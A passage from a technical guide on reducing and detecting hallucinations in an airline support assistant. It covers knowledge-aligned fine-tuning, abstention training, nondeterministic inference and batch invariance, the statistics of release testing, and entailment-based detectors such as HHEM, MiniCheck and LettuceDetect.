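The methods rank in the same order as before, but the loss is smaller. Standard fine-tuning ended only 2.6 points below where it started, because accuracy rose before it fell. The preference scores come from 200 instructions, so the gap between 50.5% and 52.3% could easily be chance, but self-distillation showed no sign of making the answers worse.

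### Training only on what the model can recall

A team can also leave the training method alone and change the examples. A typical response in an instruction dataset contains many claims, some of which the base model has never learned. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compare several ways of removing such claims, which they call knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

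1. A stronger "teacher" model splits each training response into separate claims.
2. For each factual claim, it writes five questions that the claim would answer.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. The teacher model checks whether each answer entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that entails it, and at most two get one that contradicts it.
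6. The teacher model rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced set of conversations, and fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the result. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known. They then asked the model for short biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia:

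| Training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5% |

These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while supported ones fell by half. Much of the gain came from refusing to write about obscure people. On a broader test of 500 subjects, about half of them without a Wikipedia page, the supported share rose from 76.6% to 84.2% and refusals rose from 2 to 55. The rewritten data also made the model refuse some harmless requests, including 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly for creative writing. The developer's version, which went through a much larger training process, refused about as many biographies as the Recall Rewrite model but gave more than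 twice as many supported claims. Careful data preparation therefore doesn't replace a full training process, though the two might work well together.

In a further experiment to isolate the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. The sets differed in which claims the other responses kept and, to some extent, in the number of claims per response. When all the factual claims were known, the model refused 214 biographies and 51.8% of its claims were supported. When half were known, it refused 13 and 39.5% of its claims were supported. When none were known, it refused 4 and 39.1% were supported. Most of the benefit disappeared when half the claims were unknown, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. The examples of refusing also had much less effect when the other examples stated facts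 the model could not recall.

### Training a model to abstain

A more direct approach is to keep the unknown questions and change their answers. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set of half known and half unknown questions and replaced the answer to every unknown one with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while a model that answered everything got 43.0% right. Out of 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, and correct answers fell from 43 to about 36. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank the model that answered everything higher, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticize. Longer training did almost no further harm, and accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

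R-Tuning, a well-known version of this method, samples several answers to each question and relabels questions with uncertain responses as "I don't know", according to *KARL* (2026). The same paper argues that models trained with supervised methods like this memorize particular patterns of refusal instead of learning where their knowledge ends, and proposes reinforcement learning as an alternative. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes how abstention training can leave a model refusing questions it could answer, or still answering questions it can't.

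Other forms of training can also lower error rates. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one better and one worse. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) used DPO to cut the hallucination rate of a half-billion-parameter model from 85.5% to 37.7%. More than a third of the responses still failed. They measured this with their own detector, so part of the drop could come from errors the detector misses.

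OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, improved similarly across its three public stages. In tests by Becker and colleagues, 30.7% of the claims in its biographies were supported after supervised fine-tuning, 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after reinforcement learning. Refusals rose from 9 to 229 out of 500, but the number of supported claims also rose slightly, from 4,638 to 4,860, so the later stages did not simply replace correct answers with refusals.

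### Domain-tuned and general models

In most comparisons in medicine, models trained on medical text make more errors than general models, although companies often assume that training on medical or legal text reduces errors in that field. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Google's medical model, MedGemma, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%, while its general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 87.6%, and over 97% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Physicians who reviewed the remaining errors attributed 64 to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, which more medical facts would not necessarily fix.

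*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports a similar gap between smaller models on medical questions:

| Model | Built from | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | Mistral-7B | 45% |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | Llama-2-7B | 56% |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B (medical) | Llama-7B | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | Llama-3.1-8B | 21% |

As the middle column shows, all three medical models come from different and mostly older base models than the general one, so the gap may reflect the general model's better pre-training and instruction tuning. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, although MedGemma-27B often came second. The paper warns that this is not evidence against medical fine-tuning, because the models also differed in generation, scale and overall ability. A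 fairer test would compare each medical model with its own base model.

In *MedVH*, a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, medical models did better than general ones on the standard medical tasks but hallucinated more. *MedHallu* (2025) found that general models were also better than medical fine-tunes at spotting medical hallucinations in other models' answers. Together, the comparisons show that a model's medical tuning is a poor reason to skip checking its answers, though they don't show that the tuning causes errors.

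### What fine-tuning cannot supply

A fine-tuned model's weights don't change after training ends. If the airline later changes a rule that the model learned in training, the assistant will keep giving the old answer until someone retrains it or puts the new rule in its prompt. Retraining takes time, and each round can make the model less accurate on facts it learned earlier.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested how models respond when a fact is newer than both their training data and the documents they can search. They wrote 300 questions about additions to the video game Minecraft and let the models search only older wiki pages. One question asked how many armor points copper horse armor gives a horse (the answer is 4). Llama 3.3 70B, without the pages, answered 8. Qwen3 32B had the pages and replied that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game".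 Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the pages did not contain the answer. Across 27 models, neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model said it lacked the answer. A single search of the old pages significantly raised this rate in 38 of the 40 combinations of model and settings, even though the pages didn't contain the answers.

Users also ask questions that the training examples never covered. Porwal et al. (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on questions and answers about a software library (*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*). On test questions very similar to the training ones, 44% of its answers were correct, 38% were correct but contained extra details, and 18% were wrong. The extra details may go beyond what a company's documentation supports. The model was less reliable on questions that required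 it to recall or reason about the library's new function names.

The last gap is in handling documents that the model first receives at runtime. Fine-tuning can make a model generally more faithful to retrieved text. Becker and colleagues cite 2025 work by Thulke and others, who achieved this by removing training examples that were not faithful to their sources. But an answer's faithfulness depends on the page just retrieved, which may not have existed during training, so each answer still needs to be checked against its page.

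### When a fine-tuned model loses its host

A company that fine-tunes a model through a provider also depends on that provider's schedule. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired and retiring products, sets out the end of its self-serve fine-tuning in three steps:

- **May 7, 2026:** organizations that had never run fine-tuning could no longer start.
- **July 2, 2026:** organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to create new ones.
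- **January 6, 2027:** the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI was due to shut down fine-tuned versions of several older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, on October 23, 2026. The replacements it recommends are newer base models without the customer's training. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but preview models can be retired with about two weeks' notice.

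After January, customers whose base model retires won't be able to retrain on its successor through the self-serve platform. They can move their facts into prompts and retrieved documents, or fine-tune elsewhere. Customers who run an open model themselves avoid the forced deadline but have to maintain the model.

Whichever route the company takes, the old test results no longer apply. A different base model has learned different facts, so a training set that Recall Rewrite filtered for the old model may contain claims the new one can't recall. The company also has to measure error rates again, reset the detector's threshold, and retrain the detector if it reads the model's activations. Some OpenAI customers have had to move their tests as well as their models, because OpenAI scheduled Evals, its platform for storing and running such tests, to shut down on November 30, 2026.

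## Why the same prompt can give different answers, and what MLOps tests miss

A company that fine-tunes a model, or replaces one that its provider has retired, has to test the new version before release. The usual testing methods come from MLOps, the practices teams use to test, release and monitor machine-learning models in production. These methods developed around models that predict a number or a category, and Google Cloud's guide *MLOps* says it applies mainly to such models. The methods work less well for language models, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers, but more because nobody knows straight away whether a given answer is right.

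### The conventional cycle

Suppose the airline builds a model to predict which passengers will miss their flights. Under Google Cloud's guide, the team would work through these steps:

1. Split past bookings into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train several models and tune them to find the best one.
3. Measure its accuracy on the test set, which it has not seen in training.
4. Approve it only if it beats a baseline, such as the model now in use.
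5. Try it on a small share of live traffic (a canary release) or run it against the old model in an A/B test.
6. Monitor the live predictions and inputs, and retrain the model when its accuracy drops or the data changes.

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai et al., 2017) presents 28 tests and monitoring checks drawn from experience with machine-learning systems at Google. In its example of a release threshold, the error rate on an important group of cases, such as users in one country, must be below 5% and within 1 percentage point of the previous version's. It also recommends that teams practise rolling back to an older model and set up alerts for when live data drifts away from what the model was built for.

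Several of these checks assume that the same input gives the same output. Google Cloud recommends calling the service with known inputs and checking that it returns the expected response. Breck and colleagues suggest comparing a new model's predictions with the previous version's to catch sudden drops in quality. If an unchanged model can return different outputs for the same input, a mismatch no longer shows that something has changed.

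The cycle also needs correct answers, known as labels, to compare with the predictions. An airline predicting missed flights gets labels automatically, because it knows who failed to board as soon as the gate closes. Breck and colleagues give the similar example of predicting whether a user will click on an advertisement, where a team can judge its model almost in real time. They suggest paying people to label a sample of the logged inputs when labels don't arrive automatically.

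### Random choice of tokens

The most obvious source of variation is random token sampling at temperatures above zero, which *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. In the earlier example, where "The dog chased" could continue with "cat", "ball" or "car", two runs at temperature 1 choose the same word only about half the time (0.66² + 0.24² + 0.10² ≈ 0.50). Small chances of choosing a different token also add up over a long answer. If the most likely token has a 99% probability at every step, a run will choose it 100 times in a row only 37% of the time.

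The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so starting it from the same number, called a seed, should make them repeatable. OpenAI offered a seed setting for its hosted models but promised only "mostly deterministic" outputs. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that answers still commonly vary even when the seed and the system fingerprint (an identifier for the model and server configuration) match. OpenAI may also be phasing out the setting. According to a user's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI has deprecated the setting in one programming interface and left it out of another.

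Some newer models don't let the customer choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that GPT-5 doesn't. In *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*, TMS Software quotes a notice from Anthropic saying that Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts the setting for Sonnet 5 but ignores it. A company that uses these models can't follow the common advice to test at temperature zero.

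### Rounding at temperature zero

Identical prompts often give different answers even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. This happens because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions.

The standard example is

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. An ordinary 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, but the exact value of 0.1 + 1e20 has 22, so the computer rounds it to 1e20 and the 0.1 is lost. In the second line the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. In his September 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

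Horace He shows that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result each time. The computation that produces a token's scores also normally contains no step whose order depends on which processor core finishes first, so a popular explanation for varying answers is wrong. It holds that a GPU's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, and that its additions therefore do too.

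What changes is the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together to save time. When the batch is large, each core can handle whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces and combine the partial results. Take a computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4:

- **One core, from left to right:** 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the other two fours, and the total is 1,000.
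- **Two cores, two numbers each:** The first gets 1,000 and the second gets 8. Together they make 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The exact total is 1,012. Each method gives the same total every time it runs, but the server's choice of method depends on how many other people are using the service, which a passenger can't see or control. The batch causes the problem, not the GPU, so servers that run on other kinds of processor have it too.

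The rounding differences are usually tiny, and most have no effect on the text. They matter when two tokens have almost equal scores. Suppose the airline's assistant has written "You can apply within", and the scores are 8.4121 for "30" and 8.4120 for "90". A rounding difference in the fourth decimal place can put "90" ahead. The model then computes the next token from text that includes "90", so the rest of the answer can change too, and may explain why the airline allows 90 days.

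Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so different wording is not necessarily an error.

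### Making the result independent of the batch

The remedy is to add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch, a property called batch invariance. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation that involve long sums. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use the same procedure for every batch size, but this made the operation about 20% slower. Attention is harder because its sums get longer as the text grows, and splitting them makes them considerably faster. The new code splits them into pieces of a fixed size, with any remainder in the last piece. For example, it divides 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas the usual code might use four pieces of 250, or more or fewer pieces depending on the current load.

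With these changes, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention code.

The two main open-source programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes based on this work. A single SGLang setting also makes random sampling repeatable, so the same seed always gives the same answer while different seeds give different ones. *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for an earlier version of vLLM, describes its mode as a beta feature that needs recent NVIDIA hardware and may reduce performance. Companies that run an open model themselves can use these modes, but customers of a hosted model can't switch them on.

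They don't always work, either. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, ran the same prompts alone and in batches of different sizes, and compared the complete set of scores for the next token. The table shows how many of 296 comparisons matched exactly:

| Software | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, standard | 156 | 81 |
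| SGLang, deterministic | 296 | 206 |
| Vosti | 296 | 296 |

(The vLLM and SGLang results are for the FlashAttention 3 version of the attention code. Another version did better on Gemma but still had mismatches.)

Like batch size, processing a long prompt in several parts can change the order of the sums, and so can reusing stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. In tests of these conditions, both deterministic modes again had mismatches on Gemma. Vosti, the researchers' own system, had none in 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The researchers also proved mathematically that its design keeps the scores the same, under stated assumptions about the underlying software. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text, so the table overstates how often a user would notice, but it does show that a team should test a deterministic mode on its own model before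 relying on it.

The other obstacle is that deterministic modes are slower. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the time per output token on two larger models. The deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard software, although the worst figures came from tests where requests arrived faster than the server could handle them. The paper's own system, also called Detent, keeps the fast code and fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard software.

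Other designs limit the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a constant size and reports 15 to 324% more output per second than batch-invariant methods. *LLM-42* (2026) is for servers where only some requests need repeatable answers. In one of its tests of the batch-invariant method, adding a single such request moved the whole batch onto slower code and cut output by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why companies had used deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification. Detent's results, from ten months later, make everyday use look much more practical, but only for companies that control their own servers.

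### How much accuracy changes between identical runs

Rounding differences matter to a tester mainly when they change a model's answers and not just the wording. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) checked whether this happens. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to five models, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. On some sets, the best of the ten runs was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

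Their results for GPT-4o, with a few worked examples in the prompt, show how much depends on the task:

| Task | Median accuracy | Right in all ten runs | Right in at least one run | Same choice in all ten runs | Identical text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Humorous misspellings | 90.8% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 95.2% | 0% |
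| European history | 81.5% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| College mathematics | 69.0% | 44.0% | 88.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

In college mathematics, the model got 44% of the questions right in every run, 12% wrong in every run, and the other 44% right in some runs and wrong in others. Testing it with a single run would have given an accuracy of about 69%, with no sign of this inconsistency. The most extreme case was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, which got 75% of the same questions right at least once but only 3% right in all ten runs.

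Atil and colleagues used models on other companies' servers, so they could only guess at the cause, but two observations support the batch explanation. Llama 3 8B gave identical results when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 was also more stable than the original, perhaps because no other customers were sending requests to it. If that is right, an airline's privately fine-tuned model could be more repeatable than the public model it came from, but it would still make factual errors.

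More recent tests show much smaller swings. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models at three levels of server load, using standard SGLang at temperature zero:

| Result | Qwen3-30B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.7–94.0% | 94.6–94.9% |

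Most of the changed answers cancelled out, so total accuracy moved by only 0.3 points. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* found similar stability in GPT-5, which succeeded about 96% of the time in each of three identical runs.

These figures don't prove that newer models are more stable. The mathematics problems were easy for both models, and Atil and colleagues found that models tend to vary less on tasks they do well. The number of questions also matters. Their college mathematics set had only 100, so a change in five answers could move the accuracy by five points. A release threshold of one percentage point, like the example from Breck and colleagues, could work with the newer results, but on the college mathematics set an unchanged model might pass one run and fail the next.

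### How far the contrast with conventional models holds

Conventional models, like language models, make mistakes, and training the same one twice often gives different results. Breck and colleagues list several reasons, including random starting values and the unpredictable order in which parallel processes handle the data. Even if the overall accuracy stays the same, individual predictions can change. For example, retraining the airline's model on the same bookings might change its prediction of whether a certain passenger will miss the flight.

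A trained conventional model usually gives the same prediction for the same input. If it is a neural network that runs in batches, its output could differ slightly for the reasons above. But a change from 0.31001 to 0.31002 in the predicted probability of a missed flight would rarely matter, and no later tokens depend on it.

A deterministic language model repeats its mistakes. If one passenger gets the wrong answer that they can claim the bereavement fare within 90 days of travel, everyone who sends the same message will get it too. Qin and colleagues similarly note that a system can satisfy their formal definition of determinism while computing the wrong scores. Repeatability also didn't make the answers more accurate in tests by Xin and colleagues. SGLang's deterministic mode got 93.6% of the problems right with Qwen3-30B and 94.7% with Llama 3.1 70B, about the same as the standard software.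 Determinism is useful for debugging, because an engineer can replay the passenger's message, get the same wrong answer and check whether a change to the prompt corrects it.

The real contrast combines variable outputs with two other differences that a deterministic mode does nothing about:

| | Missed-flight model | Support assistant | Effect of a deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different outputs for the same input | Rare after training | Common | Removes most or all of the variation |
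| Possible outputs | A number from 0 to 1 | Any text | None |
| When the correct answer is known | At departure | Often never | None |

Tests that compare exact text break on open-ended output. In the task on humorous misspellings, GPT-4o made the same choice in all ten runs for 95% of the questions, but it never produced identical text for any of them. A test that required the exact wording of an earlier run would have failed on every question. Atil and colleagues suggest regression tests that tolerate some variation, which requires a way to decide whether two different texts give the same answer. Software that extracts the model's choice from its text can also fail when the format is unexpected, even if the choice is correct.

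Some conventional models also lack quick labels. Breck and colleagues met teams at Google for whom labels were unavailable or extremely expensive. For a support assistant, though, this is normal. Someone has to read each answer and compare it with the policy, and a passenger who believes a false answer has no reason to complain until the airline refuses the claim. Drift monitoring can show that passengers have started asking about a new route, but it can't show that the answers about it are wrong.

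A runtime check estimates this missing label, and a company would need that estimate just as much if its model always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

### What testing at temperature zero can hide

Setting the temperature to zero makes tests easier to repeat, but it can hide how close a model is to making a mistake. Suppose the correct deadline is 30 days, and the model gives "30" a probability of 55% and "90" a probability of 45%. At temperature zero, barring rounding differences, it answers "30" every time and the test passes. If the tester draws ten answers at temperature 1 instead, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one will be "90".

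If the live assistant also runs at temperature zero, a passenger who asks exactly the tested question will never see "90". But passengers word their questions in many ways, and a slightly different wording could easily reverse a lead of 55 to 45. Repeated sampling would therefore reveal a weak answer that the ordinary test accepts. The variation in the college mathematics results is a milder sign of the same weakness, since rounding alone was probably enough to change many of the model's answers.

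Sampling also has limits. A model that gives the wrong answer "90" a probability of 99.9% will almost never produce anything else, so its answers will agree and still be wrong. A team that tests only at temperature 1 may also find failures that its users would never see. It makes sense to estimate the error rate at the live setting and use extra samples to look for fragile answers. With a mode like SGLang's, a tester can run each question with 20 different seeds and still reproduce any failure exactly. Some runtime detectors also use disagreement between answers as a sign of error.

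### How many tests are enough

Suppose that, at the live settings, the assistant gives a wrong answer to a certain prompt 2% of the time. One test of that prompt will pass 98% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is

0.98^n

If a prompt has a 2% chance of failing on each independent run, the chance that a tester sees no failures is 82% for 10 runs, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. The tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once.

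A large set of tests has the opposite problem. If 200 prompts each fail 2% of the time, an average run has four failures, and all 200 pass in less than 2% of runs. A rule that blocks the release after any failure would block nearly every release, including ones that changed nothing. Engineers call such tests flaky, and may start to ignore them or rerun them until they pass. Allowing a certain number of failures is more useful, but choosing that number requires an estimate of the normal failure rate.

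A team more often wants to know the error rate across all its users' questions. Suppose it takes a random sample of n questions, checks the answers and finds no errors. The true rate could still be above zero. The highest rate p that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean test only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

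| Tests without a failure | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Errors in 100,000 answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 5,800 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | about 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

The rate in the middle column is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. But if a test of 500 answers finds no errors, a company that answers 100,000 questions a month still can't rule out 600 wrong answers a month. If the test finds one error, the limit rises to about 0.95%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 3,000 answers without an error. At two minutes per answer, checking them takes 100 hours, and the team has to repeat the check whenever it changes the model.

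The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the questions users will ask. Running 50 questions ten times each produces 500 results, but if each question always passes or always fails, as it does with a deterministic model, the repeats add no information about the model's errors. The team has then effectively run only 50 tests, and the limit is 5.8%, not 0.6%.

Testers also tend to concentrate on common questions. Atil and colleagues note that in many applications a few kinds of input are very frequent and a great many are rare. Good test results may therefore be a poor guide to how the application will answer a passenger with an unusual ticket, a connecting flight on another airline and a bereavement. The questions change after release too, when the airline opens a route or a storm cancels a day's flights.

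Errors can build up further when an application uses several models in sequence. Atil and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system with four classifiers, each of which is stable 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, all four work as expected in only 81% of conversations (0.95⁴). Testing one component at a time would miss most of that loss.

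## Checking an answer against its source documents

When an assistant answers from retrieved documents, a detector can compare the answer with the text the assistant received. The detector doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer, so a company can keep the same detector when it changes models. The detector does need a classifier that can judge whether one text entails another. Several small open models do this, some by scoring whole claims or answers and others by labeling individual words.

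### Scoring claims one at a time

An entailment classifier takes a source and a claim and returns a score for how well the source supports the claim. One example is HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) from Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. Its scores run from 0 for no support to 1 for full support. When the source is "I am in California", the claim "I am in United States" scores 0.65. Swapping the two sentences lowers the score to 0.13, because someone in the United States could be in any state.

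A detector can use such a classifier to check a whole answer:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Split the source into passages.
3. Score every claim against every passage.
4. Keep the highest score for each claim, since one supporting passage is enough.
5. Combine the claims' scores by taking their minimum or their mean.
6. Flag the answer if the result is below a threshold.

Suppose the airline's bereavement page has three passages:

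- **A:** The bereavement fare covers travel after the death of a parent, child, sibling or grandparent.
- **B:** Passengers must request the fare before departure and send a death certificate or funeral notice.
- **C:** Passengers can change an unused bereavement ticket once without charge.

The assistant tells a passenger that the fare covers the death of a parent, that the airline needs a death certificate or funeral notice, and that passengers who have already flown can claim a refund of the difference within 90 days. It has invented the refund. A classifier might give these scores:

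| Claim | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fare covers the death of a parent | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| The airline needs a certificate or notice | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Passengers can claim a refund within 90 days after flying | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the answer if it uses the minimum score, 0.06, but passes it if it uses the mean, 0.66. In a longer answer, one low score lowers the mean even less. With nine claims at 0.96 and the invented refund at 0.06, the mean is 0.87.

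The minimum has the opposite weakness, because one mistake by the classifier is enough to flag a correct answer. If the classifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, the minimum will flag 14% of correct answers with three claims and 40% of those with ten. The minimum is still the better rule for refund terms, where a single false claim can cost the passenger money.

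Splitting the answer into claims is harder than it looks, since a single sentence can contain several. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a detector of the same name, gives the example of a summary sentence in which airlines consider both weather and labor problems beyond their control, and experts disagree. The sentence contains four claims, one about the airlines' view and one about the experts' view for each problem. The source doesn't support the claim that experts disagree about weather, because the expert it quotes accepted that excuse.

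A language model can split a sentence into separate claims before checking it, but this didn't reliably improve accuracy in the paper's tests. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points and that of the best MiniCheck model fell by 1.4, while checking took two to four times as long. Rewriting sentences to replace pronouns and other references to earlier text didn't help either. A team can therefore start by checking whole sentences. Splitting them is still useful for showing a reviewer which part of a sentence is wrong.

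### Labelling each word

A token-level detector marks the unsupported words directly, without first splitting the answer. Kovács and Recski (2025) built their detector, *LettuceDetect*, on ModernBERT, an encoder model. An encoder can use the words on both sides of a token, whereas a model that generates text can use only the earlier ones.

LettuceDetect joins the source, the question and the answer into one input of up to 4,096 tokens. A small final layer gives each token in the answer a probability of being unsupported. During training, the source and question provide context, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. The software joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into a span, which an application can highlight. Flagging any answer that contains a span works like the minimum rule, because one unsupported phrase is enough to flag the whole answer.

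In the airline's answer, such a detector should highlight only the words about the refund. It can also pick out a small error in an otherwise correct sentence. In one training example, an explanation of quartiles includes the claim that the third quartile "splits the highest 75% of the data". The source has the lowest 75%, or the highest 25%, so the label covers only the words "highest 75%".

### The main open detectors

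HHEM, MiniCheck and LettuceDetect are all small enough for a company to run itself:

| Detector | Input | Parameters | Output | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Source and answer | About 110 million | One score for the answer | About 1.5 seconds for 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | One document and one sentence | 770 million | One score for the sentence | About 12 sentences a second on a GPU |
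| LettuceDetect | Source, question and answer | 150 or 396 million | One probability per token | 30 to 60 answers a second on a GPU |

(The MiniCheck speed follows from the paper's figures: checking 13,000 sentences cost $0.24 at $0.80 per GPU-hour, which is 18 minutes.)

Vectara trained the first version of HHEM on entailment data, then on summaries and other texts labelled for consistency. That version could read only 512 tokens of source and answer combined, but HHEM-2.1-Open has no fixed limit. The newer model is a version of Google's FLAN-T5-base, according to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*. It gives the whole answer a single score unless the application splits the answer first. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* compares the old model with HHEM-2.1 on a summary of the film *Boyhood* that added a director and two writers whom the source did not mention. The old model scored the summary's consistency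 with the source at 0.98, and HHEM-2.1 scored it at 0.26.

MiniCheck's main contribution is its training data. Ordinary entailment datasets rarely require a model to combine sentences, so GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact depends on two sentences. For example, an airline document might say "Blue card holders can bring a second bag free" and "Every student receives a Blue card", which together support the claim that students can bring a second bag free. GPT-4 then wrote a second document without one of the sentences, so the new example was very similar but its claim was unsupported. About 14,000 synthetic examples, plus 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, were enough to train the model.

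*MiniCheck* compared detectors on sentences from ten datasets, using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported sentences a detector accepts and the share of unsupported ones it rejects. MiniCheck-FT5 scored 74.7%, GPT-4 75.3% and AlignScore, the best earlier specialized model, 70.4%. Running the test with GPT-4 cost $107, more than 400 times as much as with MiniCheck-FT5. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result doesn't show that MiniCheck-FT5 can match current ones. Random guessing scores 50%, so a balanced accuracy of 75% also leaves many errors.

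### RAGTruth and what it measures

LettuceDetect learned from RAGTruth, which is also the most common test for detectors of this kind. To build it, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave 2,965 prompts to six language models from 2023 and collected 17,790 answers. The prompts covered three tasks:

- answering everyday questions from three web passages
- summarizing news articles
- describing a restaurant or nightlife business from structured data and customer reviews

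Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each answer, and a third reviewed the answer if they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. The labels distinguish information that conflicts with the source from information that has no basis in it, and the second kind was much more common. They also separate obvious cases from subtle ones. Annotators marked an error in 43% of answers, and the rate ranged from 14% for GPT-4 to 66% for Mistral-7B. *LUMINA* (2025) gives the usual split as 15,090 answers for training and 2,700 for testing.

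Results on RAGTruth usually include F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table compares the open version of HHEM with the larger LettuceDetect model:

| Task | HHEM precision | HHEM recall | HHEM F1 | LettuceDetect precision | LettuceDetect recall | LettuceDetect F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 67% | 54% | 60% | 66% | 75% | 70% |
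| Summaries | 76% | 32% | 45% | 64% | 56% | 60% |
| Business descriptions | – | – | – | 90% | 87% | 89% |

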